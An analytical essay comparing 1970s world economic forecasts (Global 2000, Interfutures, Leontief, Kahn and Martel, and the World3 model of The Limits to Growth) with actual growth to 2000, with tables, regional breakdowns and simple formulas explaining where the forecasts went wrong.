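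The report's summary of these tables carelessly says output per head would rise by 53%, but the tables show 57%, from $1,473 to $2,311. The lower percentage comes from rounding the two amounts to $1,500 and $2,300 before comparing them. Rounding also turned a 144% rise in total output into 145%.

Another, more important slip is in the figure for output per head in the less developed countries in 2000. The tables give it as $587, but the projected output of $3,452 billion divided by the projected 5,028 million people is $687. The text uses the wrong figure when it says that income in these countries would average less than $600 and that people in industrial countries would gain $20 for every $1 gained in poor ones. With the correct figure, they would gain about $14 for every $1.

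According to the World Development Indicators, the World Bank's main database, world output in 2000 was about 2.15 times its 1975 level, having grown by a little over 3.1% a year. *Global 2000* had projected 2.44 times, so it overestimated annual growth by about half a percentage point and output in 2000 by about 13%. Its projections for 2000 were 3% too high for population and 10% too high for output per head. Output per head rose by about 42%, so the projected rise of 57% was a third too large.

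Most of the error arose in the first ten years. From 1975 to 1985 the world economy grew by about 3.2% a year rather than the projected 4.1%, so the projection was about 9% too high by 1985. Over the next 15 years, projected growth of 3.3% a year was close to the actual 3.1%. The agencies correctly expected growth to slow, but they expected the slowdown ten years later than it happened.

Barney notes that the World Bank had already lowered its growth forecasts before the report came out. Between 1976 and 1979 it cut its forecast for industrial countries in the 1980s from 4.9% to 4.2%, and its forecast for developing countries from 6.3% to 5.6%. The report said that updated projections would show somewhat lower growth, but it printed the old ones because the agencies had already used them to estimate demand for food, energy and minerals.

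### Interfutures and Leontief

The OECD's Interfutures team worked out four main scenarios for 1975 to 2000. In A, the high-growth scenario, growth continued at the record rate of 5% a year. This required the rich countries to agree on growth as a goal, use less energy for each increase in income and keep lowering trade barriers. In B2, the moderate scenario, social conflict delayed these changes. In C, relations between rich and poor countries broke down and aid fell to 0.1% of the rich countries' output. In D, the United States, Japan and the European Community put up trade barriers against one another.

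The table compares these scenarios with the other two studies. The Commonwealth Secretariat calculated the growth rates for Interfutures from the original report. The errors are approximate because statisticians still revise the data for 2000.

| Projection | Output, growth per year | Output per head, growth per year | Error in output in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hudson Standard World #1* | 4.3–5.5% | 3.4% | +39% to +85% |
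| Interfutures A (high growth) | 5.0% | 3.4% | +57% |
| Interfutures B2 (moderate growth) | 4.4% | 2.8% | +36% |
| Interfutures D (protectionism) | 4.3% | 2.7% | +33% |
| Interfutures C (North–South breakdown) | 3.5% | 1.9% | +10% |
| *Global 2000* | 3.6% | 1.8% | +13% |
| Actual, 1975–2000 | 3.1% | 1.4% | |

The four scenarios should be judged as a set, because a single scenario is not a forecast. A set should cover the plausible outcomes, and this one did not. The world grew more slowly than in the worst case, although the breakdown assumed in that case never happened. Growth in the OECD countries was within the range, at about 3% a year, but growth in Eastern Europe, Latin America and Africa was lower than in any of the four scenarios. In 1980 the Commonwealth Secretariat described most of the scenarios then available as pessimistic.

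Leontief's figures are not in the table because he worked back from the UN's goal of a narrower income gap. That goal required growth of 6.9% a year in developing countries and 3.6% in developed ones, according to *Resources*' *The Stubborn Gap between Rich and Poor Nations*. Leontief (1980), in *The World Economy of the Year 2000*, gives each group's population and income per head in 1970, which imply world output of about $3.3 trillion, 85% of it in the developed regions. At the two required rates, world output would have grown by about 4.3% a year over 30 years. It actually grew by about 3.3% a year.

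### Why growth fell short

The main mistake was to treat the boom of 1950 to 1973 as normal. Several of its causes could work only once or for a limited time. The Commonwealth Secretariat lists American aid to rebuild Europe, falling tariffs, cheap energy and food, and the movement of workers into economies short of labour. *The Planetary Product in 1980* adds that other countries were adopting American technology and management. A country can grow quickly by copying existing methods, but this source of growth shrinks as it catches up.

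Growth in the industrial countries fell from almost 4.8% a year in the 1960s to about 3.4% in the 1970s. The World Bank called 1973 "a turning point in the pattern of world economic expansion", but it was reasonable at the time to think that the oil shock had only interrupted the boom. Interfutures A assumed that industry would recover the productivity lost in the recession. *The Planetary Product in 1980* concluded that the world was probably in a "creative pause", not at the start of an era of sluggish growth. From 1980 to 2000, the world economy grew by about 3% a year, a little more slowly than during the supposed pause.

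Economists still disagree about how much of the productivity slowdown came from expensive oil, how much from the end of catch-up growth and how much from fewer important inventions. The question is hard to settle because, as *The Planetary Product in 1980* explains, productivity growth is the growth left over after counting increases in labour and capital, so it includes any errors in counting them.

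Debt was the second cause. After 1973, oil-importing developing countries kept growing partly by borrowing from commercial banks. According to the Commonwealth Secretariat, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) listed 18 countries with debt-servicing problems by the end of 1978. *Global 2000* still projected growth of 5.6% a year in Latin America up to 1985, and the Interfutures scenarios ranged from 5.3% to 7% up to 2000. In 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up its debt payments, and new lending to the region largely stopped. Latin American output per head was lower at the end of the 1980s than at the beginning.

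None of the forecasters allowed for the Soviet collapse. *Global 2000* projected that output in the USSR and Eastern Europe would double, from $996 billion in 1975 to $2,060 billion in 2000. This was a sensible extrapolation. Soviet growth had slowed from 5.9% a year in the 1950s to 2.7% in 1973–80, and the agencies projected 3.3% and then 2.8% for the region. But communism collapsed, and the region's output in 2000 was no higher than in the mid-1970s. The shortfall was about $1.1 trillion, or 7% of projected world output. China made up for much of it by growing far faster than the projected 3.8%.

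*Global 2000* assumed no major political disruption, and the Soviet collapse broke that assumption. But the collapse can't explain the 9% error that had already built up by 1985, when the Soviet Union was intact and still growing. Most of that error came from expecting the rich countries and Latin America to keep growing almost as fast as they had before 1973.

### Exchange rates and prices

The forecasts used market exchange rates, so the fairest test also uses them. Maddison's estimates, which use purchasing power parity, show slightly faster world growth, about 3.2% a year from 1975 to 2000. Against this figure, the *Global 2000* projection looks only 11% too high.

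This comparison makes the projection look more accurate than it was, because using PPP would also have raised the projected growth rate. Doubling the output of the less developed countries in the 1975 table, the largest correction Barney mentioned, raises projected world growth from 3.6% to 3.8%. The projection is then about 15% too high, close to the 13% error when neither the projection nor the outcome uses PPP.

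*The Planetary Product in 1980* shows how much such adjustments depended on judgement. Its author added a "Third World Supplement" to correct the understated output of poor countries, and allowed himself "an occasional tinkering" with figures he could not believe, provided he told his readers. The study put the less developed countries' share of world output at 25% in 1980, compared with 19% for 1975 in *Global 2000*, though the two studies drew the line between rich and poor countries differently.

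The choice of exchange rate makes an even larger difference to totals today. Statistics Times' *Gross World Product* (2024), which uses IMF figures, puts world output in 2024 at $110 trillion at market rates and $184 trillion at PPP, or 68% more. For 2025, the same site's *Gross World Product per capita* (2025) puts output per head 78% higher at PPP than at market rates. Real production cannot have changed that much in a year, so most of the increase in the gap must come from exchange rates and revised price data.

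Official figures may also miss some growth because statisticians find it hard to value new kinds of goods. DeLong (1998) estimated world output per head in the year 1 at $404 in 1990 dollars without an allowance for new goods and at $109 with one, which implies much more growth since then. If official figures also understated growth after 1975, the forecasts were less wrong than they look. But the figures for the boom, from which the forecasters took their trend, have the same problem, so it does little to explain why growth was slower after 1975.

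### Simple baselines and regression to the mean

A forecaster in 1975 who extrapolated the boom's growth of 5% a year would have overestimated world output in 2000 by 57%. *Global 2000* was far more accurate. But a forecaster who used the average growth rate since 1900, 2.9% a year, would have been only 5% too low, or 7% too low against Maddison's own figures. That estimate would have been more accurate than every projection in the table, including those from elaborate computer models.

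However, starting the average in 1900 is a convenient choice in hindsight. HumanProgress says the world economy has grown more than a hundredfold since 1820, an average of about 2.4% a year. A forecast at that rate would have been about 16% too low in 2000, slightly worse than *Global 2000*. A forecaster in 1975 could also reasonably have left out the years of world war and depression. The average since 1900 did well because it combined very bad decades with very good ones, and growth over the next 25 years was in between.

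Statisticians call this pattern regression to the mean. An unusually good period normally owes something to luck or to temporary causes, so the next period tends to be closer to the average. A forecaster can allow for it with a simple formula:

expected growth = long-run average + *r* × (recent growth − long-run average)

Here *r* is the share of the difference between recent growth and the long-run average that lasts. If *r* is 1, the recent trend continues, and if it is 0, growth returns to its average immediately. With a long-run average of 2.9% and recent growth of 5%, a forecaster who expected half the difference to last would have predicted about 4%. Actual growth was a little over 3.1%, so only about a tenth of the difference lasted.

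Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, found that the same pattern is strong in individual countries. A country's growth in one decade poorly predicts its growth in the next, and very fast growth usually falls back towards the world average. They used this result to argue against forecasts that extrapolated the rapid growth of China and India.

Goldman Sachs economists, writing for VoxEU, compared their 2011 projections with growth over the following decade, and the results give this argument mixed support. Growth fell short in most economies, and far short in Russia, Brazil and much of the rest of Latin America. But China, India, Indonesia and the United States grew slightly faster than projected. Regression to the mean is a good starting point for a large group of countries, but it can be badly wrong about the few that most affect the world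 total.

The same check showed that the American economy grew only slightly faster than the economists had projected but became much larger relative to others than they had projected, because the dollar rose sharply during the decade. Comparing growth rates alone would have hidden this error. Forecasting the size of economies in dollars also requires forecasting exchange rates.

Most long-run projections today rest on a model of labour, capital and technology in which poorer countries gradually catch up with richer ones. In 1979, Interfutures A similarly assumed that productivity in the other OECD countries would converge on an American trend of 1.84% growth a year. Liu and McKibbin report in their survey that such projections mostly agree about rich countries but differ widely about developing ones. The evidence for catching up is weak outside groups of similar countries, and growth in poor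 countries has tended to stop and start. American output per head, by contrast, has grown by around 2% a year for 150 years, which is why forecasters often use the United States as the benchmark.

Liu and McKibbin argue that long-term projections should be judged by the decisions they lead to, because the figures are unlikely to come true. This makes sense for a government that wants to know whether its pension system could survive both fast and slow growth. It is less convincing when the decision depends on the growth forecast being roughly right, as it did for a Latin American government that borrowed in 1978 because it expected its economy to grow by 5.6% a year.

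### A century or more ahead

Over longer periods, the range of possible average growth rates narrows, but the range of possible output becomes much wider. The IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, collected 148 scenarios of world output for its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000). Average growth to 2100 ranged from 1.1% to 3.2% a year, with a median of 2.3%. The world economy in 2100 would be about three times its 1990 size at the lowest rate and 32 times at the highest.

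Statistical work on the past has not reduced this uncertainty much. *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson, 2022) used output per head in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 to calculate the range of likely paths over the next hundred years. Pooling the countries made the ranges narrower than studying each one alone, but they were still very wide.

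In *The Next 200 Years*, Kahn expected output per head to rise from $1,300 in 1976 to $20,000 in 2176, according to the blog post *Herman Kahn's Great Transition* (2018). With the 15 billion people he also expected, the world economy would reach $300 trillion, more than 50 times its 1976 size. By 1979 he had roughly halved his estimate. He thought the economy would probably level off at 20 or 30 times its 1979 size, although he believed the earth could support a hundredfold increase or more.

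The blog post calls Kahn's predictions "outstandingly accurate" based on population, commodity prices and poverty, but doesn't test his output forecast. World output per head at PPP was about $26,000 in 2025, but that figure can't be compared directly with the forecast because it is in today's prices, which are more than four times those of 1976, and uses a different kind of exchange rate. A direct comparison would wrongly suggest that the forecast had come true 150 years early.

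The growth rate gives a better comparison. For output per head to rise from $1,300 to $20,000 in 200 years, it must grow by an average of just under 1.4% a year, and it has grown at about that rate since 1973. But Kahn expected growth to be fastest at first and then slow, so on his path it should have been well above that average so far. The world could still reach $20,000 by 2176, but only if growth does not slow as he predicted.

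## Industrialisation and the regions: who was expected to grow

*Global 2000* overestimated world output in 2000 by about 13%, but its errors for most regions were much larger. The agencies projected too much growth for the Soviet bloc, Latin America and Africa and far too little for China, and these errors partly offset one another in the world total.

### The parts of the total

*Major Global Modeling Studies* gives the projected growth from 1975 to 2000 as 4.5% a year in the less developed countries and 3.3% in the developed ones, a group that included the Soviet bloc. The table below breaks these rates down by region, using figures from Barney's report. The actual rates are approximate and come from World Bank data and Maddison's estimates. The last column applies the actual rates to Barney's 1975 output figures to show roughly how much each region contributed to the error in the world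 total.

| Region | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year | Forecast minus actual output in 2000 (trillions of 1975 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, Western Europe, Japan, Australia, New Zealand | 3.5% | 3% | +0.9 |
| USSR and Eastern Europe | 2.9% | 0% | +1.1 |
| Latin America | 5.0% | 3% | +0.4 |
| Africa | 4.7% | 2.7% | +0.2 |
| China | 3.8% | 7% | −0.8 |
| Rest of Asia and Oceania | 4.7% | 5% | −0.1 |
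| World | 3.6% | 3.1% | +1.7 |

The overestimates total $2.6 trillion, and the underestimates, nearly all for China, offset about a third of that. If China had grown only as fast as the agencies projected, their world total would have been 21% too high instead of 13%. These calculations use a growth rate of 7% a year for China. If it grew by about 9%, as its official statistics show, the world total was only about 6% too high, but the forecast for China was even further off.

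By the same rough calculation, the less developed countries as a group grew by about 5% a year, slightly faster than the agencies had projected. Without China, they grew by only about 4%, below the projected 4.8%.

Errors also cancelled out among countries that shared a projected growth rate. South Korea and the Philippines were both projected to grow by 4.9% a year, but South Korea grew by about 8% and the Philippines by about 3%. The projection was close to their average despite being badly wrong for each country.

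The agencies expected output per head to rise only slightly, or even fall, in several countries of Africa and South Asia. They were right to be pessimistic about sub-Saharan Africa, where output per head was lower in 2000 than in 1975, and even so their growth forecast for Africa as a whole was too high. But in India, output per head rose by more than three-quarters.

### Japan, the Soviet Union and China in 1985

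Kahn and Martel ranked the world's largest economies by their expected size in 1985. They put the United States at $2 trillion in 1973 dollars, Japan and the Soviet Union at $1 trillion each, and France and West Germany at $500 billion each. China came next at $250 billion, level with Canada, Italy and Britain. They allowed a margin of 20% either way. Japan has about half as many people as the United States, so these figures implied similar output per head, and Kahn and Martel thought Japan's would probably be higher by 1985.

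In 1985 Japanese output per head was less than two-thirds of the American level at market exchange rates. Two years later it was higher, and it stayed higher until about 2000. Most of the change came from the yen, which roughly doubled in value against the dollar between early 1985 and the end of 1987. At purchasing power parity, Japanese output per head peaked at about 85% of the American level around 1990. The forecast was therefore two years early at market exchange rates and wrong at purchasing power parity, which is the better test of how productive Japan had become. Kahn and Martel had seen Japan grow by about 10% a year while it caught up with richer countries, and they expected too much of that growth to last.

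Kahn and Martel came surprisingly close to explaining the Soviet collapse, though they did not forecast it. Their list of other possibilities includes a "troubled and disintegrating" Soviet Union, an idea they took from the dissident Andrei Amalrik. They also remarked that a Soviet state with a parliamentary government could never hold the old Russian empire together, because that required a secret police. Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed political control and allowed contested elections in the late 1980s, and by the end of 1991 the republics had become independent. Kahn and Martel gave the possibility no probability or date, so they deserve little credit as forecasters, but a planner who read them in 1974 would have known what to watch for.

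They argued that people overestimated China's importance and that Japan would matter more for the rest of the twentieth century. They were right, measured by output at market exchange rates. Japan's economy was about four times as large as China's in 2000, and China did not overtake it until 2010. In their ranking for 1985, they also overestimated China themselves, expecting its economy to be 12.5% of the size of America's when it was about 7%.

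They were wrong about China's growth, leaving it out of the "six dynamic areas" in which they expected growth of 6% a year or more: Japan, the smaller economies of Chinese-influenced East Asia, Eastern Europe, southern Europe, Brazil and Mexico, and most of the oil exporters. Of these, only the small East Asian economies kept up such growth to 2000.

They were also too cautious about India, which they called probably the hardest case. They thought its output per head should grow by at least 2.3% a year, which would multiply it by ten in a century. It has grown by about 3.5% a year since then.

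### What Leontief's model required

Leontief's team used input-output tables to work out what poorer countries would have to do to narrow the income gap. Dividing each purchase in such a table by the buying industry's total output gives a recipe, such as the amount of steel that goes into a dollar's worth of cars. In *The World Economy of the Year 2000*, Leontief writes the whole system as

*x* − *Ax* = *y*

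Here *x* lists the total output of each industry, *A* lists the inputs each industry needs per unit of output, and *y* is what remains for final users such as households, governments and investors. An analyst can choose *y* and calculate how much each industry must produce, or start from what the industries can produce and calculate how much will be left for final users.

For example, suppose that to make a dollar's worth of goods, factories need 40 cents of factory goods and 20 cents of farm products. Farms need 50 cents of factory goods, such as fertiliser and machinery, for every dollar of output. To supply households with another $10 billion of factory goods, factories must produce an extra $20 billion and farms an extra $4 billion. Of the extra factory output, $8 billion goes back to factories and $2 billion to farms, which leaves the $10 billion for households.

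The world model contained a table of this kind for each region. In his Nobel lecture, Leontief (1973) had planned for 28 groups of countries and 30 pollutants, but the team used 15 regions and eight pollutants. They linked the regions through an imaginary world pool for each traded product. Each region bought a fixed share of what it needed from the pool and supplied a fixed share of world exports. Further coefficients gave the buildings and machines an industry needed to expand.

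Fontela (2000), in *Leontief and the Future of the World Economy*, explains that the team had comparable prices for only eight countries and estimated most of the regional tables from how the mix of inputs used by industries in those countries changed with income per head. Fontela sat on the expert group that reviewed the study for the UN, and he writes as an admirer.

He also shows why the UN's original targets would have left the income gap at 12 to 1. Output was to grow by 6% a year in developing countries and 4.5% in developed ones, but with population growing by 2.5% and 1%, output per head would grow by 3.5% a year in both. To bring the ratio down to 7.7 to 1 by 2000, the team needed output growth of 7.2% a year in developing countries and only 4% in developed ones.

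Such growth takes a lot of investment. If each extra dollar of yearly output requires $4 of new buildings and machines, an economy growing by 7% must spend 28% of its output on them, before replacing any that wear out. The study put the required investment at 30 to 40% of output. According to *Resources*, the UN's own minimum target was 20%, and most developing countries invested far less than 30%. Farm output in the developing regions would also have to increase fivefold.

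This arithmetic has held up quite well. South Korea and China grew at the speed the study required, and both invested more than 30% of output for much of the 1980s and 1990s. But the Soviet Union also invested about 30% in its last decade and grew slowly, so high investment was not enough to ensure fast growth.

The team also ran the calculation in reverse. They required developing countries to balance their external payments with normal amounts of aid and foreign capital, and used the model to calculate how fast those countries could grow. In this run, developing countries grew 5.4% a year and developed countries 3.9%, and the income ratio barely changed, ending at 11.2 to 1. This came much closer to what happened. Fontela estimates the actual ratio in 2000 at 12.3 to 1 at constant exchange rates.

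The growth rates behind that run were much less accurate. Fontela puts actual growth from 1970 to 2000 at 4.1% a year in developing countries and 2.5% in developed ones, so the run was 1.3 or 1.4 points too high for both groups. Because the two errors were about the same size and in the same direction, they cancel out in a ratio. Fontela's estimates may be somewhat low, since together they imply world growth of about 2.8% a year, while World Bank data show about 3.3%. But the errors would still cancel out if both estimates were half a point higher.

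He credits the study with foreseeing Latin America's debt crisis of the 1980s. When the team imposed fast growth, the yearly trade deficit of middle-income Latin America rose from $0.4 billion in 1970 to about $85 billion in 2000, and interest payments became enormous. But the model produced a deficit almost as large for low-income Asia, which had no crisis on that scale. Part of the projected deficits came from the model's design. *Resources* pointed out in its review that price changes had no effect on what countries bought, sold or produced. A country with a growing deficit could not devalue its currency and export more.

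The same weakness kept the model from showing how poor countries might industrialise by exporting. The model largely held fixed what each country was good at producing. In *The future of the world economy*, an appraisal for the Kiel Institute, Agarwal, Spinanger and Stecher note that the study expected heavy industry to drive growth in developing countries. South Korea did build steelworks and shipyards, but the East Asian economies first grew rich by exporting clothing, toys and simple electronics, and China later did the same on a larger scale.

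### The Lima target

Developing countries also wanted a larger share of the world's industry. At a UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) conference in Lima in March 1975, governments set a target of raising that share from about 7% of world industrial production to at least 25% by 2000.

How close developing countries came to the 25% target depends mainly on whether China is counted, and UN industrial statistics in the 1970s usually left it out of the developing group. With China included, developing countries accounted for a little under 25% of world manufacturing in 2000, measured by the value that factories add to the materials they buy, and they passed 25% a few years later. Without China, their share in 2000 was only about 17%. It was lower still without South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, which had been poor in 1975 but no longer were.

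On the broad definition, the target was close to a correct forecast, even though it was set as a goal. The delegates in Lima wanted industry to spread across the developing world, but more than half of the developing countries' share in 2000 came from East Asia. Latin America and Africa gained little or nothing.

### From factories to services

Kahn and Martel expected the richest countries to develop a "post-industrial economy", with most people working in services, between 1986 and 2020. Later, they expected people to spend most of their time on what they called quaternary activities, which are done for their own sake. *The Next 200 Years* gives examples such as reading, painting, games, ritual and gourmet cooking. According to *Herman Kahn's Great Transition*, Kahn expected this second change to be nearly complete worldwide by 2176.

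Jobs moved into services when forecasters expected them to. Manufacturing employed about a quarter of American workers in 1970 and employs about 8% today, while services employ around 80%. Services now provide about half of all jobs in the world and manufacturing about 14%.

The move to quaternary activities is harder to judge because Kahn's definition changed. In 1974 it covered services that people consume for their own sake, which could include paid work in tourism or entertainment. By that definition the change is well under way. In *The Next 200 Years* the term mostly meant unpaid pursuits, and the evidence for a move to those is mixed. German workers work about a third fewer hours a year than West Germans did in 1970, but American hours have fallen by only about 5%. If hours keep falling at the American pace, paid work will still fill most of the working week in 2176.

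Kahn also expected countries to pass through the stages in order, industry before services, but many have not. Dani Rodrik's *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016) compared 42 countries and found that those that industrialised later began to lose industrial jobs sooner and at much lower incomes. In Britain, Sweden and Italy, manufacturing's share of employment peaked when income per head was around $14,000 in 1990 prices. In India and much of sub-Saharan Africa, the share seemed to peak at about $700. Latin America also lost industry early, but most of the Asian exporters did not.

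Rodrik's explanation combines trade with labour-saving technology. Modern factories need fewer workers, and a country that opens to trade without being good at manufacturing has to compete with countries that are. Workers leaving the land then go into street trading and other low-paid services. The peaks he found may not all be final, since manufacturing's share of employment has risen again in several African countries since the 2000s. Even so, neither Leontief's team nor the delegates in Lima planned for a country moving from farming to services with hardly any industry in between.

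### Could anyone have foreseen China's rise?

By 1980 there was good evidence that China would grow faster. Its leaders had turned towards economic reform in December 1978, farmers were beginning to work their own plots again, and the government was opening special zones to foreign investors. Japan, Taiwan and South Korea had shown how quickly a poor East Asian country could catch up. Kahn and Martel had written that Chinese-influenced cultures seemed better than the West at adapting industrial methods to their own needs, but they did not apply this to China.

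The projections in *Global 2000* date from 1977, before China's reforms, and could not have allowed for them. But Maddison's estimates show that China's economy had grown by about 4.4% a year from 1952 to 1978, despite a famine and the Cultural Revolution. Continuing that trend would have given a better forecast than the 3.8% in *Global 2000*.

However, nobody in 1980 could know that China's reforms would last. Mao had been dead for only four years, and Chinese policy had changed violently several times since 1949. Hungary and Yugoslavia had also tried market reforms under communist rule, with modest results. Growth rates also tend to regress to the mean, which made a long boom less likely. Forecasters who did predict rapid catch-up mostly chose the wrong countries. Kahn and Martel, for example, chose Brazil, Mexico and Eastern Europe, using reasoning that might have led them to China.

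The first answer is more convincing about the direction of the boom, and the second about its size. It was sensible to forecast growth above 3.8%, and the scenarios should have included the possibility of 7% or more for a quarter of a century. In 1982 China's own leaders set a goal of quadrupling output between 1980 and 2000, which required growth of 7.2% a year, and on Maddison's estimates they roughly achieved it.

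Even a modest chance of such a boom should have raised the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gave China a one-in-five chance of growing by 7% a year from 1975 and otherwise expected 4%. The probability-weighted average of the two outcomes is an economy 3.2 times as large in 2000 as in 1975, while *Global 2000* projected one 2.5 times as large.

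## World3 and The Limits to Growth

Most forecasters of the 1970s projected population and economic output separately. In *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows and colleagues modeled them together with food, resources and pollution, so that each could limit the others. In most of their computer runs, growth continues into the twenty-first century and then turns into collapse. Data up to about 2020 fit the growth in some of these runs quite well, but they are little help in judging the collapse, because the processes that cause it in the model had barely begun by then.

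### How the model works

World3 consists of stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that builds up, like water in a bath, and flows fill or drain it. At each step the computer adds the inflows to each stock, subtracts the outflows and uses the new stocks to calculate the next flows.

| Stock | What adds to it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Population | births | deaths |
| Industrial capital (factories and machines) | investment | wear |
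| Farmland | clearing new land | erosion, building |
| Non-renewable resources | nothing | use by industry |
| Persistent pollution | emissions from industry and farming | natural breakdown |

Population and industrial capital drive growth, since a larger population has more children and more factories can build more factories. The other stocks limit that growth. If food per head falls too low, death rates rise. Pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests, and as resources become scarce, obtaining them takes capital away from other uses.

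Meadows and colleagues kept the model simple. It has no countries, trade or wars. One resource stands for all fuels and metals, and one pollutant stands for long-lasting poisons such as lead, mercury and pesticides. They fitted the model to data from 1900 to 1970 where they could and guessed the rest. For example, they had hardly any figures on how global pollution affects life expectancy, so they assumed that ten times the 1970 level would do almost no harm and a hundred times would do a great deal. They argued that the connections between the stocks matter more than the exact numbers, because changing the numbers might shift the date of a collapse but would not usually prevent it.

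Delays make the model overshoot its limits. Meadows and colleagues illustrated this with the insecticide DDT. They calculated that if the world began to cut its use of DDT in 1970 and stopped completely by 2000, the amount in fish would keep rising for more than ten years and would not return to its 1970 level until 1995.

Such delays do little harm when growth is slow. But if pollution grows by 4% a year and its effects take 20 years to appear, pollution is already 2.2 times the level that caused the harm by the time people notice it.

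### The resource loop in numbers

Running out of resources is what ends growth in the standard run, which assumes no great change in policies or values. Two equations give the core of the process:

output = *K* × (1 − *x*) / 3

yearly change in *K* = *i* × output − *K* / 14

Here *K* is industrial capital, *x* is the share of that capital needed to obtain resources, and *i* is the share of output that goes into new industrial capital. Every $3 of capital produces $1 of output a year, and capital lasts 14 years on average. In *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008), *x* stays at 5% until nearly half of the original resources are gone, then climbs steeply, reaching 60% when a quarter are left.

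Suppose the world has $300 billion of capital and invests a third of its output. When *x*, the share of capital used to obtain resources, is 5%, output is $95 billion a year. New investment is about $32 billion and about $21 billion of capital wears out, so capital grows by 3.4% a year. When *x* is 60%, output is $40 billion and new investment is about $13 billion, which is too little to replace the capital that wears out, so capital shrinks by 2.7% a year. Growth stops when *x* reaches about 36%. In the full model, the decline also spreads to farms, which depend on industry for fertiliser, machinery and energy.

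The timing depends on how fast resource use grows. Meadows and colleagues used this formula for the life of a reserve:

years = ln(*r* × *N* + 1) / *r*

*N* is the number of years the reserve would last if use stayed constant, and *r* is the yearly growth in use. They assumed a 250-year supply in 1970. If use grows by 4% a year, the supply lasts 60 years. The first half lasts 45 years and the second half 15, so *x* rises from 5% to 60% in about a decade, leaving little time to respond. Doubling the supply adds only 16 years, while halving the growth in use to 2% adds 30.

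### The main runs

The table summarises four runs. Its dates are approximate because Meadows and colleagues left the vertical scales off their graphs and made the time axis deliberately vague. The dates for the standard run come from the 1992 version of the model, as reported by the economist William Nordhaus in *Lethal Model 2* (1992). In that version, food per head peaks even earlier, in 1994.

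| Run | Change from the standard run | What ends growth | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | resource depletion | industrial output per head peaks about 2010, population about 2035 |
| Doubled resources | twice the resources | pollution | around the 2030s and 2040s |
| Comprehensive technology | doubled resources, recycling, pollution control, higher farm yields and perfect birth control | soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution together | later in the twenty-first century |
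| Stabilised world | technology, two-child families and limits on industrial growth | deliberate choice | levels off in the first half of the century, without collapse |

Meadows and colleagues reached the technology run by removing one limit at a time. With more resources and recycling, pollution ended growth. When they cut pollution per unit of output by three-quarters, food ran short. When they also doubled farm yields, industry quadrupled and brought the pollution crisis back. Replacing the higher yields with perfect birth control postponed the food crisis by only about 20 years.

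In another run by Meadows and colleagues, holding the population constant from 1975 was not enough either, because industrial capital kept growing until resources ran out. They also found that the policies of the stabilised run no longer worked if governments waited until 2000 to start them.

These results depend heavily on how the runs represent technology. The runs introduce most improvements as one-off changes in 1975, while industry grows exponentially. If output grows by 4% a year, 35 years of growth cancels a three-quarters cut in pollution per unit of output. If pollution per unit instead fell by 4% every year, total pollution would stay roughly constant.

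### What the book claimed about 2000

The world economy is still growing in 2000 in all the runs in *The Limits to Growth*. Meadows and colleagues thought the earth probably could not support the growth rates of their time "much beyond the year 2100, if that long". People often say, mistakenly, that the book predicted collapse by 2000. Turner found this claim in academic journals, schoolbooks and a 2002 report by the UN Environment Programme.

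Critics also say the book predicted that oil and many metals would run out by 2000. The claim comes from a table that gives three lifetimes for each of 19 resources. Some examples are below, in years from about 1970.

| Resource | Known reserves, constant use | Known reserves, growing use | Five times known reserves, growing use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Tin | 17 | 15 | 61 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
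| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Iron | 240 | 93 | 173 |

Growing use would have exhausted the known reserves of ten of the 19 resources by 2000. With five times the reserves, only gold would have run out by then. Critics usually quote only the shorter lifetimes. Known reserves are only what companies have found and can extract profitably, and Meadows and colleagues wrote that actual supplies would also depend on costs, new technology and substitutes. They concluded that most of the important resources would be "extremely costly" in the 2070s.

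However, *The Limits to Growth* did warn of shortages before 2000. It said there would be a "desperate land shortage" by then if population growth and the land needed per person did not change. It also quoted a warning that silver, tin and uranium might be scarce by the turn of the century. Most of these warnings were conditional, but a reader could easily have taken them for forecasts.

### Nordhaus's criticisms

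Nordhaus first attacked this kind of model in *World Dynamics: Measurement without Data* (1973), which mainly addressed Forrester's earlier world model. He objected that Forrester had not tested his assumptions against data and had left out technical progress and the substitution of plentiful materials for scarce ones. Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had compared single relationships in the model with data in which everything else was changing too.

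In 1992 Nordhaus reviewed *Beyond the Limits*, a sequel by three of the original team, and found the model little changed. He argued that scarcity raises prices, which encourages people to use less, look for substitutes and invent better methods. He showed how this could work with a standard economic formula in which output depends on technology, labour, resources, land and capital. He estimated that a 1% increase in labour raises output by 0.6%, in capital by 0.2%, and in resources and land by 0.1% each.

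If land is fixed and capital grows in line with output, these figures imply:

growth of output per head = (*h* − 0.2*n* − 0.1*m*) / 0.8

Here *h* is the rate of technical progress, *n* is population growth and *m* is the yearly fall in resource use. If the population grows by 1.5% a year and resource use falls by 1%, output per head still rises as long as technical progress exceeds 0.4% a year. Productivity in the industrial countries grew faster than that for most of the twentieth century.

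But the calculation assumes that labour and capital can replace resources fairly easily. Nordhaus acknowledged that if they can't, the scarcest input becomes more and more important to output, unless new technology reduces the need for it. World3 is close to this case, because its industry needs a certain amount of resources for each unit of output. The disagreement is therefore largely about how easily labour and capital will replace resources when these are much scarcer than they have ever been, which past data can't settle.

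Meadows and colleagues did consider prices, in a separate model of single resources that also included substitution and improvements in mining. In this model a 400-year supply of chromium lasted 125 years, and doubling the supply added only 20 years. World3 itself has no prices, but it allows for better technology by keeping the share of capital used for extraction at 5% until about half the resources are gone. This only partly answers the objection, because it doesn't explain why technology should then fall so far behind.

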